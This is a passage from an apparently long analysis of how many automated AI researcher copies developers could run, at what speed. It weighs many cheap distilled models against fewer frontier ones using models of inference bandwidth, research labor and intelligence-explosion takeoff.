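Spreading the same batch over more chips speeds up each copy but proportionally reduces the number of copies, so total output stays the same. Shrinking the batch also speeds up each copy, but it wastes bandwidth because fewer copies share each read of the parameters. In the bottom row, parameters make up about 95% of the data moved, and total output is one-fifteenth of the top row's. Whether the extra speed is worth the lost output depends on how much of the research has to happen in sequence.

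Both ends of the example are optimistic by today's standards. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) fits a similar calculation to 111 measured runs of an open model on Nvidia chips. It finds a fixed delay of about 5 milliseconds per step, which alone would limit a copy to 200 tokens a second. Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them at once, could raise that to about 600. Dean's calculation assumes no delay from communication between chips, and its fastest copies would need a step every 0.7 milliseconds.

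At the other end, the limit is how fast the chips can do arithmetic. A chip running 440 copies at 45 tokens a second generates 19,800 tokens a second. That takes 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, by the rule of thumb of two operations per parameter for each token, which is four times what 100 H100s can do in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. Recent chips are about four times faster in 4-bit arithmetic, so they could reach 45 tokens a second per copy only by running at their full rated speed. Epoch AI estimates that real systems reach about 65% of that speed, at which each of the 440,000 copies would generate about 30 tokens a second.

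### How much a smaller model adds to the count

Dean expects distillation to reproduce the best model's abilities in much smaller models, so in the forecast the most intelligent model shrinks from 10 trillion to 2 trillion parameters during 2027. Over the same period, its ability rises from that of a median human researcher to far beyond that of any human.

| Quarter of 2027 | Specialized chips | Parameters | Copies | Tokens per second, each |
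|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4,000 | 10 trillion | 300,000 | 230 |
| Second | 6,000 | 10 trillion | 400,000 | 290 |
| Third | 8,000 | 5 trillion | 500,000 | 360 |
| Fourth | 10,000 | 2 trillion | 600,000 | 430 |

Dean's summary gives a higher estimate than the table, about a million copies at 50 times human speed by the end of the year.

The same formula can be used to estimate the effect of not shrinking the model. It reproduces the fourth-quarter figures if each group has six chips and 360 copies, each still with a 25 GB cache. Six chips move 4,320 TB per second. The parameters take up 1 TB and the caches 9 TB, so each copy writes 4,320 / 10 = 432 tokens a second. If the model still had 10 trillion parameters, they would take up 5 TB, and each copy would write 4,320 / 14 = 309 tokens a second. To keep the speed at 430, the company would have to cut the number of copies from 600,000 to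 about 340,000.

So making the model five times smaller increases its speed by only 40%, because most of the data being moved is cache. The gain is larger once arithmetic is included, because at 65% of rated speed the 10-trillion-parameter model could manage only about 220 tokens a second with 600,000 copies. The smaller model would then be about twice as fast. If each copy's cache also shrank to a fifth of its size, the bandwidth formula would make the smaller model five times as fast.

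Cache size therefore matters as much as model size, and it is hard to predict. Storing the full cache for a model of the width and depth Dean describes would take about 250 GB per copy, ten times the figure in the forecast, and Dean does not explain the difference. But some current models compress their caches heavily. Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, would need only about 0.7 GB for the same 20,000 tokens, by Epoch AI's figures. A developer distilling a model for long research tasks may get far fewer extra copies than it expects unless it reduces the cache as well as the number of parameters.

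The assumption that ability can rise while size falls is harder to check. GPT-6.1 Sol's results on the Vals RSI Index are consistent with it, since Sol matched Astra's average score at about an eighth of the cost. But OpenAI does not publish the sizes of these models, and on other research tests its cheaper models still score much lower than its more expensive ones.

### From tokens to human workers

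Comparing the number of AI copies with a number of human workers requires estimating how many tokens equal a day of human work. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025) shows how sensitive the comparison is to that estimate. It estimates that OpenAI's models produce about 19 trillion tokens a day.

One way to convert tokens into people is by the speed of thought. A person thinks at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so OpenAI's output would equal the work of 80 million people. The other way is by the number of tokens a model needs for a task. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for a full day's work. On that basis, the same output would equal the work of 2.4 million to 24 million people.

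Epoch AI combined the two methods into an estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. These workers could do only the tasks that AI could already do. An older method, which divides a company's compute by the estimated computing power of a human brain, gives about 100,000.

Dean's 300,000 copies in early 2027 would generate about 6 trillion tokens a day. Converting tokens to people by the speed of human thought makes that equivalent to 25 million people, while converting by GPT-5's token use gives between 0.75 million and 7.5 million.

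### Why the first expert-level systems may be few

Greenblatt, in *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*, argues that the first systems to match top human experts could be scarce. A model can often solve harder problems by reasoning for longer, so a developer might first reach expert level with a system that uses a great deal of inference on each task. The argument comes with a rough calculation:

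$15 million an hour / $300 an hour / 10 × 4 = 20,000 human equivalents

The $15 million an hour is a leading company's entire compute budget about three years ahead. Greenblatt started from OpenAI's spending of about $5 billion in 2024, or $570,000 an hour, and assumed that it would triple each year. A top human expert costs $300 an hour, and the AI costs ten times as much for the same work. The factor of 4 accounts for an AI's ability to work around the clock.

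If the company spent only Dean's 6% of its compute on running researchers, it could run 1,200 of them. Dean's forecast for a similar company in the same year is equivalent to at least 750,000 people.

The estimates differ mainly because they assume different amounts of inference for an hour of human work. Greenblatt assumes $3,000 worth. At GPT-5.6 Sol's launch price, that would buy 100 million output tokens, which is 100 to 1,000 times as many as GPT-5 used on an hour-long software task.

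Current research agents cost far less than $3,000 an hour. Anthropic's agents in the weak-supervision project cost about $22. But Greenblatt's estimate is for the first system that is a top expert at everything, and such a system may need far more reasoning than current agents use. The experiments on predicting research results offer some support for this, since the leading models judged ideas better at higher reasoning effort. The $3,000 figure is still an assumption.

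The scarcity might not last long. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-4o mini, a year and a half after GPT-4, was roughly as capable and about 100 times cheaper, or about 20 times cheaper per year. If AI-driven research raised that rate to 50 times per year, 20,000 human equivalents would become a million within a year. In reply to a comment, Greenblatt said the scarcity could plausibly last three months or less. Even a short period could matter, because by the time expert-level AI is plentiful, the same budget could also run a few much more capable systems.

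Distillation can reduce the compute needed per run, because a student model can learn to reach the teacher's answers with less reasoning. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) mentions reports that OpenAI may have trained its o3 model on data from many runs of the earlier o1. In this way, a system that can be run only 20,000 times could teach one that can be run far more often.

### What made earlier estimates so large

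Greenblatt was responding to estimates by Holden Karnofsky, Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, which implied tens or hundreds of millions of human equivalents. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Karnofsky estimates that the compute used to train the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for a year. His estimate uses Ajeya Cotra's framework, in which training a model takes far more compute than running it.

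The earlier rules of thumb, six operations per parameter for each training token and two for each written token, show where such numbers come from. The compute that trained a model on D tokens can write

6 × parameters × D / (2 × parameters) = 3 × D tokens

The number of parameters cancels out, so a model of any size trained on 100 trillion tokens could write 300 trillion with the same compute. If a person thinks at a rate of 240,000 tokens a day and works 250 days a year, that is 60 million tokens a year, so the model's output would equal a year's work by 5 million people. Larger training runs use more data, which makes this number higher.

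But this assumes that a model needs no more tokens than a person to do the same work. If it needs 100 times as many, the 5 million workers become 50,000, which is close to Greenblatt's figure. Ord also notes that using 100 times as much inference per task cuts the number of copies by a factor of 100. The first human-level systems could cost more than the people they match.

*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* describes Davidson's framework, which also builds on Cotra's approach. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy addresses part of the problem by counting a task as automatable only if AI is good enough to do it and there is enough compute to replace everyone who does it. By that standard, a system that could do AI research very well would not yet have automated it if there were too little compute to run enough copies.

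Some AI developers still expect large numbers. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects that by about 2027 the resources used to train a powerful model will be able to run "millions of instances" of it at 10 to 100 times human speed. He runs Anthropic, so he knows more than outsiders about what its models cost to run. But the essay describes a future system, and the number of instances depends on how much reasoning that system needs.

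### What the figures for 2026 show

The hardware forecasts have held up well. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the AI Futures Project judged that compute growth was mostly on pace with the scenario. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025 and puts OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 at about $50 billion. That is $5.7 million an hour, slightly above the $5.1 million that Greenblatt's growth rate implies for 2026. OpenAI expects its data centers to reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Dean forecast about ten gigawatts for the leading company.

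The share of compute that runs research agents is growing quickly from a low base. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months as a share of its research compute. That share must have started below 1%, since it cannot exceed 100%. Dean forecasts a share of 4% of all compute for 2026. About half of OpenAI's compute went to research and development in 2025, so 4% of the total would be about 8% of research compute. If OpenAI has reached that level, its share six months earlier would have been about 0.08%.

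OpenAI's use of agentic tokens grew only about 22-fold over the same period. The company may have moved to models that use more compute per token, or the two figures may cover different teams. Either way, token growth and compute growth are not interchangeable.

Prices give a rough idea of how many copies such a budget could support. If OpenAI spent 4% of $50 billion on research agents, it would have about $5.5 million a day. A copy that wrote 50 tokens a second without stopping would write 4.3 million tokens a day.

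| Model | Price per million output tokens | Daily cost of one copy | Copies for $5.5 million a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $50 | $216 | 25,000 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $10 | $43 | 130,000 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.50 | $2.16 | 2.5 million |

These are customer prices for output alone. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower, but agents also have to read, which adds to the bill.

OpenAI probably runs far fewer agents than this now. Its figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday means 1,000 researchers would have about 1,000 agents running around the clock.

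Better software also lets the same chips run more copies. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol helped rewrite the low-level code that runs its models. This cut serving costs by 20%, so the same budget can run 25% more copies. Sol also improved the small model used for its own speculative decoding, which made token generation over 15% more efficient.

Different hardware may improve speed. SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI planned to run GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips, each the size of a silicon wafer. By Dean's figures, one such chip has nearly 6,000 times the bandwidth of an H100 but only 44 GB of memory. A model the size of Dean's would need more than 110 of them just to hold its parameters, so the chips suit a small number of very fast copies, or a much smaller model.

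### Common mistakes in counting

Several mistakes can change the result by a factor of ten or more.

- Treating all models' tokens as equally valuable. GPT-6 Sol's tokens cost a fifth as much as Astra's, so the table above gives it five times as many copies. On the Vals RSI Index, however, the two had similar scores and Sol's total bill was 88% of Astra's. By that measure, the 130,000 copies of Sol would do only as much work as about 28,000 copies of Astra.
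- Giving the number of copies without their speed. Dean's 1,000 chips can run 440,000 copies or 1,000, and neither number means much alone.
- Leaving out what agents read. Epoch AI estimates that the world's newest Nvidia chips could write 20 billion tokens a second if each request had 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million if each had 128,000. Reading also costs money. Suppose an agent on GPT-5.6 Sol reads 25 tokens for each one it writes, and nine-tenths of that input qualifies for OpenAI's 90% discount on repeated text. At launch prices, reading adds about $27 to the $30 cost of a million output tokens.
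- Counting only the active parameters of a mixture-of-experts model. Different tokens use different parts of the model, so a large batch uses nearly all of it. A chip system serving Kimi K2.6 to many users has to move all trillion parameters at each step.
- Using the same chips twice. Karnofsky's estimate reuses the compute from a training run to run copies, but a developer that wants to keep improving its models also needs that compute to train the next one.
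- Treating running time as finished work. OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays measure how long agents ran, not how much they accomplished. Over the six months to July 2026, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

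## Trading quality against number and speed

Ten times as many researchers do not make research ten times as fast. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that under the standard economic model of research, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. A developer that hopes to replace its frontier model with many cheap ones is also assuming that enough weaker researchers can match a stronger one.

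Doubling the number of research teams may not double the number of discoveries, partly because two teams can discover the same algorithm. Copies of a single model are especially prone to this overlap. Anthropic's nine agents converged on a few approaches when they had no separate starting directions.

Some steps also have to be done in order. Suppose a project needs ten rounds of experiments, each with 20 hours of training and four hours of an agent's work, for a total of 240 hours. An agent ten times as fast would save 36 hours. Ten agents working side by side would save no time if each round depended on the results of the one before. A better agent that needed only seven rounds would save 72 hours.

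Experiments are limited too, because extra researchers bring no extra chips for testing ideas.

### What ten times the labor buys

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, put labor and experiments into one equation:

R = (bL)^α × (cC)^(1−α)

R is research input, which drives progress. L is cognitive labor, C is experiment compute, and b and c are constants that set the units. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, is the weight of labor relative to experiments.

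Extra copies add less to L than extra speed does, because copies get in one another's way:

L = speed × copies^λ

The parallel-work exponent λ is also between 0 and 1. If λ were 1, ten copies would do the work of ten. At 0.6, they do the work of 10^0.6, or about four. With experiment compute held fixed, ten times the copies multiplies research input by 10^(αλ), and ten times the speed multiplies it by 10^α. (In their main simulation, Davidson and Houlden apply λ to R as a whole, which gives the same answer for copies but a smaller one for speed.)

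Their median values are 0.5 for α and 0.6 for λ, though they know of no good evidence for the value of λ. A higher α is also plausible. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests 0.7, because labor makes up about 70% of all research and development spending.

| Setting | Ten times the copies | Ten times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 | 2.0 times the research input | 3.2 times |
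| α = 0.7, λ = 0.6 | 2.6 times | 5.0 times |

Davidson and Houlden's full range for αλ, from 0.15 to 0.6, puts the value of ten times the copies between 1.4 and 4.0. The AI 2027 forecasters asked AI researchers how much a tenfold cut in compute would slow them down, and the typical answer was 40%. That implies an exponent of about 0.22 on compute, and so an α of about 0.78, which supports the higher α. But the researchers were guessing about conditions they had not worked in.

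The same equation gives a break-even point for a cheap model. If it costs a tenth as much as the frontier model, the developer can run ten copies for the price of one, and at λ = 0.6 those ten do about as much as four would without overlap. Each cheap copy must therefore do at least about a quarter as much useful work as a frontier copy, whereas a tenth would be enough if their work didn't overlap.

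### Work a cheap model cannot do at all

This break-even point assumes that a cheap copy does the same work as a frontier copy, only less of it. Tadepalli's model drops that assumption. Research consists of many tasks, AI can do some share a of them, and people have to do the rest. Tasks are complements, meaning that a surplus of one makes up only partly for a shortage of another. Even with unlimited AI labor, research then has a ceiling:

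ceiling = human-only research × (1 − a)^(−1/(1−σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one thing can replace another. Tadepalli sets it at 0.61. If AI can do half of the tasks, the ceiling is 5.9 times what the human team would achieve alone. If AI can do 80% of them, the ceiling is 62 times.

Suppose a frontier model can do 80% of the tasks and supplies as much labor as ten human teams. Tadepalli's full formula puts research at 9.9 times the human-only rate. Now suppose a cheap model can do only half the tasks but supplies the labor of a hundred teams. Research runs at 5.5 times the human-only rate, and extra copies can't raise it past 5.9. The shares are invented, but the pattern holds whenever the cheap model can't do something the project needs.

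Tadepalli's estimates from real trends are more favorable to cheap models. For AI progress to keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and staff, both the share of tasks AI can do and the research it gets from each unit of compute would have to grow fast enough. In 80% of Tadepalli's simulations, the tighter limit was research per unit of compute, which a good distilled model improves. But the estimates cover growth rates over several years, so they don't show which model to run today. They also assume that a model can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it, which poorly describes the uneven results on research tests.

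### Exchange rates between ability and number

Other researchers have tried to price ability directly in copies. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use

effective AI labor = inference compute × e^(γ × ECI)

where ECI is the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. From earlier work on trading training compute for inference, they put γ at roughly 0.15 to 0.3. One extra point of ability is then worth 16–35% more copies, and ten times the copies makes up for a gap of about 8 to 15 points.

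These rates are hard to believe over large gaps between models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, so 11 to 120 copies of the older model should equal one copy of the newer one. Yet in METR's speedrun test, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both newer than 3.7 Sonnet, made no real gain in five days, while Opus 4.8 did. Running more copies of a model that makes no progress doesn't replace a model that does. Cunningham and colleagues warn that their figure is out of date and combines two studies with different tasks and models.

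In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Greenblatt estimates that once AI can match top human researchers, each tenfold rise in effective compute brings three times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed, and an improvement of about 1.2 standard deviations in ability. A standard deviation here measures how widely ability varies among people in a profession. In a field of two million people, going from two standard deviations above the median to three means rising from about 50,000th place to 2,700th.

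More copies and higher speed together multiply the amount of work by only 3.75, and the rest of the tenfold gain goes into ability. Greenblatt's median guess is that the first year of fully automated research would bring six such steps. Those steps would turn 20,000 copies at 50 times human speed into about 20 million at 200 times human speed, and raise their ability by 7.2 standard deviations.

The figure for ability is based mostly on tests that people also take. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 1.2 standard deviations on the LSAT, a law school admission test, by 0.5 on the SAT, and by 1.0 and 1.4 on two parts of the GRE. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-4 used ten to thirty times as much effective compute. OpenAI's models also improved by about one standard deviation in both competitive programming and mathematics from o1-preview to o1, and again from o1 to o3. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times the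 compute of o1, and Greenblatt assumes a similar increase from o1-preview to o1. Comparisons with human brain size and with the Go program AlphaGo Zero suggest a gain of two or more standard deviations for each tenfold increase in compute.

Exams are weak evidence for a claim about research, and Greenblatt puts "huge error bars" on the number. The rate also describes one plausible way to use a gain in effective compute, not a rate at which a developer could trade ability for copies.

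Most of the gain goes into ability, but Greenblatt still expects developers to run many weaker copies, because some work benefits from more copies and gains little from more intelligence. Developers will also want several generations of models within a year, which requires shorter training runs and therefore smaller, faster models. The starting rate of 50 times human speed already includes a factor of two for varying the compute spent on each step and handing some work to a cheaper, faster model.

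### When the savings go to experiments

A developer can run the same number of automated researchers on a distilled model and use the freed chips for experiments instead of more copies. As an illustration, the following calculation uses the AI 2027 forecast's compute shares of 6% for agents and 35% for experiments.

A model that costs a tenth as much needs only 0.6% of the compute to run the same number of researchers. That frees 5.4 points and raises the share for experiments to 40.4%. But 35 / 40.4 is 0.866, so if the cheap model gets over 13% less from each unit of experiment compute, the developer has lost more than it saved. In general,

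break-even loss = share freed / (experiment share + share freed)

An even cheaper model, at a hundredth of the price, raises the break-even loss only to 14.5%, because there was little to save in the first place. The share of compute that agents use matters much more. The table keeps experiments at 35% and the cheap model at a tenth of the price.

| Agents' share of compute | Share freed | Experiments' new share | Break-even loss |
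|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9 points | 35.9% | 2.5% |
| 6% | 5.4 | 40.4% | 13.4% |
| 12% | 10.8 | 45.8% | 23.6% |
| 20% | 18.0 | 53.0% | 34.0% |
| 35% | 31.5 | 66.5% | 47.4% |

Nobody outside the companies knows which row applies. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much of any lab's research spending goes to inference. In METR's speedrun test, where experiments made up 70–90% of most runs' cost, the break-even loss would be between 9% and 28%.

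Measured differences in judgment can easily exceed these limits. When Bansal and colleagues had models predict which ideas would work, Kimi K3's expected share of the best available gain was 42% below GPT-6 Astra's. If experiments lost value in the same proportion and the weaker model cost a tenth as much, the savings would make up for the loss only if agents used at least about 28% of compute. The tradeoff is better for debugging. GPT-5.6 Terra fixed almost as many bugs as Sol at half the price, and fixing a known bug requires few choices about which experiments to run.

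Under the research-input equation, using the savings to run more copies helps more than using them for experiments. With the median values, putting the extra 5.4 points into experiments raises research input by 7%, while using them to run ten times as many equally good copies doubles it. By the same equation, those copies could waste three-quarters of their experiment compute before the developer was worse off. The gap between this 75% limit and the 13% limit comes entirely from the equation's assumption that more of either labor or experiments can always make up for less of the other.

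### Whether labor can replace experiments

Better thinking can replace some experiments. A careful researcher can test an idea on a smaller model, stop a bad run early or notice that an old result already answers the question. But eventually the researcher still has to try the idea at a realistic scale.

A more general form of the equation lets the elasticity of substitution vary:

R = (α × L^ρ + (1 − α) × C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

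with elasticity 1 / (1 − ρ). As ρ approaches 0, this becomes Davidson and Houlden's equation, which has an elasticity of 1. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a ρ of −0.2 means that even an unlimited supply of superintelligent labor would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. The table applies the formula with equal weights and λ = 0.6.

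| Elasticity | Ten times the copies | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 times | No limit |
| 0.83 (ρ = −0.2) | 1.9 times | 32 times |
| 0 | No gain | No gain |

A mild bottleneck would greatly affect a long explosion of AI progress, but it would have very little effect on a developer's decision about whether to run ten times as many copies. That decision changes only if the elasticity is close to zero.

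Compute might limit how much extra research labor can achieve. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between the two from how AI companies divided their spending between staff and compute as relative prices changed. When they counted all research compute alike, labor and compute were strong substitutes. When they accounted for the rising cost of frontier-scale experiments, the elasticity was about zero, meaning that labor could barely replace compute. The results differ because a unit of compute has become cheaper while a frontier-scale experiment has become more expensive.

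Cunningham and colleagues call these findings inconclusive, and Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, say the data and assumptions behind the whole debate are weaker than most people realize. The cleanest test would randomly assign amounts of labor and compute to research teams. Cunningham and colleagues suggest two cheaper tests: varying AI labor instead of human labor, or asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

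Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* supports the pessimistic estimate for one kind of research. The algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. Post-training and agent software need smaller experiments, so extra labor probably helps more there. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth in its model if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. The range of tasks an AI model can do therefore matters as well as the number of copies.

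### A ceiling on parallel work

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a July report from Epoch AI, Trammell (2026) argues that λ cannot be constant, because every tenfold rise in copies would then bring the same proportional gain, however many were already running. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, for example, because they would have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds.

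Trammell therefore adds a second limit. Effective research input is the smaller of the supply of researchers and the amount of work that current tools can divide, coordinate and put back together. These tools include agent teams and simulators that let engineers test many changes at once. Once the supply of researchers exceeds that amount, a developer gains nothing from extra copies until it improves the tools.

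The long-run outcome depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If it keeps up with the supply of researchers, the usual forecasts hold. If it rises more slowly than that supply but faster than technology overall, progress still explodes, but later. If it rises just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than human ones. New copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and records without years of training, so Trammell expects a large one-time jump in how many can work together. But copies of one model share its biases. In Trammell's example, a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Shared biases are a reason to mix models from different families, even if some are weaker, and to doubt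 that more copies of one cheap model will find what fewer copies missed. Zhong and colleagues' experiment with extra proposals also supports that doubt.

### A company with one week

The case for large gains from more and faster researchers rests partly on a thought experiment in Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. NormalCorp is a future AI company with 4,000 researchers and engineers and a year to work. SlowCorp has 800, none of them better than NormalCorp's median, and only one week, but the same total amount of computing to use in that week. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's progress in a tenth of a year or less.

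AutomatedCorp changes the conditions in the other direction, with 200,000 world-class researchers and the equivalent of 50 years to work. Greenblatt and Lifland argue that if losing staff, time and talent would slow a company at least tenfold, gaining them should speed it up by a similar factor. Greenblatt's best guess is a 20-fold speedup.

The argument fails if today's companies happen to be near the point where extra labor stops helping. A wheat farm, for example, would lose most of its crop with a hundredth of its water but would not grow much more with a hundred times as much. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that AI research is near such a point, because the compute available to researchers has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without making labor useless or all-important. That reply is weaker if near-frontier experiments are the scarce input. Frontier models grew over the same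 years, so the number of such experiments a company could run rose far less than its compute did.

The thought experiment is also hard to apply to the choice between cheap and frontier models, because it changes number, speed and quality all at once. Even a correct guess about the total effect would not show which of them caused it. Its assumptions about number are still useful. To allow for crowding, Greenblatt and Lifland use an exponent of 0.7 on headcount for the increase from 800 to 4,000 people, but only 0.3 from 4,000 to 200,000. At 0.3, ten copies do the work of two, so a model at a tenth of the price breaks even only if each copy does half as much useful work as a frontier copy. At 0.7, a fifth is enough. A small team can therefore gain from cheap copies that would not be worth buying for a company already running a hundred thousand.

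### Training a better model instead

Chips that run researchers could also train a better researcher. Epoch AI describes the trade with

output ∝ I × T^c

where I is inference compute, T is training compute, and c is probably around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. If c is 1, doubling either one doubles output, and doubling both quadruples it. A fixed budget then produces the most when the developer splits it evenly between training and running the model. A company that pours everything into copies of an existing model is wasting an opportunity, because one training run improves every copy.

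Davidson and Houlden estimate a larger advantage for training. In their estimate, doubling training efficiency is worth as much as running four times as many copies, because it allows a more capable model and reduces the compute needed to run models. Without that reduction, doubling training compute would be worth about 2.8 times as many copies. This estimate draws on small machine learning experiments and on how much productivity varies among people, so it is only a rough guide to research.

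Epoch AI's formula also assumes that doubling the number of copies doubles their output. That is reasonable for answering customers' questions but not for research, where copies repeat some of each other's work. If this overlap reduces the value of copies but not of training, the best split gives training a larger share, about 62% of the budget at λ = 0.6 and c = 1.

Epoch AI gives distillation as one example of using extra training compute to reach the same performance with less inference compute. But such trades usually work over only a few orders of magnitude. Training also takes weeks or months, while a developer can start more copies of an existing model right away.

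### When to choose many and when to choose few

A developer can use these arguments to check its own situation, one kind of work at a time.

| | Favors many cheap researchers | Favors few strong ones |
|---|---|---|
| Structure of the work | Separate pieces that a program can check | Long chains in which each step depends on the last |
| Cheap model's limits | It does the same tasks less efficiently | It cannot do some necessary tasks |
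| Experiments | Small and quick | Close to frontier scale |
| Agents' share of compute | Large, so a lower price saves a lot | Small, so wasted experiments cost more |
| Copies already running | Few | So many that they repeat one another's work |

Searching for bugs in existing code meets most of the conditions that favor cheap models, while choosing changes for the next large pre-training run meets most of those that favor strong ones. As agents use more of a developer's compute, cheap models should become the better choice for more of the work between these extremes, provided that coordination improves enough to keep the extra copies from repeating one another's work.

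A developer could measure the value of extra copies, which is the most uncertain number here. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training NanoGPT more efficiently, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. If every group has the same chips for experiments and ten agents make twice as much progress as one, then αλ is about 0.3, which is Davidson and Houlden's median. Giving the same problem to a single frontier agent that costs as much to run as the ten cheap ones would directly test the trade between quality and number.

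## Putting the lag and the loss into a takeoff model

A developer that runs its research on cheap models has to keep replacing them as AI improves. Takeoff models forecast how fast AI could improve once it does much of the research. Three of the main takeoff models assume the developer has a single automated workforce that draws on its best AI. They leave out the lag, which is the time a cheap model takes to reach an ability the frontier model already has, and the loss, which is how much less value each cheap copy provides than a frontier copy would.

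### A workforce that improves as soon as its software does

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask what would happen if AI took over all of AI research while the number of chips stayed fixed. The developer could run far more automated researchers than there are human ones, so progress would speed up at once. It would keep speeding up only if better software added research labor faster than new improvements became harder to find. They conclude from past trends that progress probably would keep speeding up.

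They consider two obstacles: limited compute for experiments and the months it takes to train each new generation of models. They think developers could work around both, because better algorithms also shorten experiments and training runs.

Davidson and Houlden turned the argument into a simulation. Their law of software progress is

dS/dt = a × R^λ × S^(1−β)

S is the level of software, and R is the research input from labor and experiments described in the last section. The exponent λ discounts parallel work, β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find, and a is a constant. A second equation supplies the labor:

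L = d × S

where d is another constant. When software doubles, research labor doubles at the same moment.

With experiment compute fixed, the two equations give a simple rule:

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(β − αλ)

Here α is the weight of labor relative to experiments. The result depends mainly on r = αλ/β, the number of times software doubles when researchers double their total effort so far. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Davidson and Houlden's median for r is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The table uses their median of 0.3 for αλ.

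| r | Change in the time for each new doubling |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 37% longer |
| 1.2 | 3% shorter |
| 3.6 | 14% shorter |

The median is only slightly above the threshold, and it depends on several judgement calls. Davidson and Houlden started from a measured value of 1.4 for computer vision. They raised it to about 4 to allow for gains in ability and improvements after pre-training, then lowered it to 1.2, mainly because researchers would have a fixed amount of hardware and because returns tend to get worse as a field matures.

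The takeoff model's unit of software doesn't show whether research runs on cheap or frontier models. Software doubles when the developer can run twice as many copies on the same chips, or when a gain in ability helps research as much as doubling the copies would. A half-price version of today's model and a smarter model at today's price can therefore count as the same amount of progress.

An appendix gives an estimate of r between 1 and 2, based only on savings in running costs, including savings from distillation and from giving easy tasks to smaller models. With r above 1, progress could accelerate even if a developer only made its existing AI researcher cheaper to run and never built a smarter one.

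### How much progress fits into a year

The simulation starts when AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden estimate that this would speed up software progress by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. They assume that software has recently doubled every three months, so at the median it would double about every 11 days. In the simulation, software can improve by the equivalent of 6 to 16 years of recent AI progress before it reaches a ceiling.

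| Progress at the recent rate | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

These are years of overall AI progress, about half of which has come from more computing power. Making three years' worth of progress through software alone therefore requires six years' worth of software progress at its past rate.

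One variant of the simulation allows for retraining. Each time the pace of progress doubles, training time has to halve, which uses up one doubling of software. If software previously had to double five times before the pace doubled, it now has to double six times. The results barely change, with a 57% chance of three years' progress in one year and a 19% chance of ten years' progress in one year. Retraining slows the acceleration, but it also slows the later deceleration because training runs can get longer again. Even in this variant, labor rises as soon as software does.

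### Coding and research taste as separate inputs

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives the automated workforce two skills: coding labor, which determines how fast a developer can carry out experiments, and research taste, which determines how much the developer gains from each one.

The model has three stages. In the first, AI learns to replace the developer's entire coding staff. In the second, its research taste improves until it matches the best human researcher, at which point it can do all of the research. In the third, AI improves itself without human help.

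More coding labor adds less and less as the developer runs short of experiment compute. Better research taste keeps helping because it gets more out of the same experiments. The project therefore examines whether improvements in taste alone could make each doubling of AI's contribution to research take less time than the last. The answer depends on how much more a top researcher learns from an experiment than a median researcher does, how quickly AI's taste improves, and how quickly ideas get harder to find.

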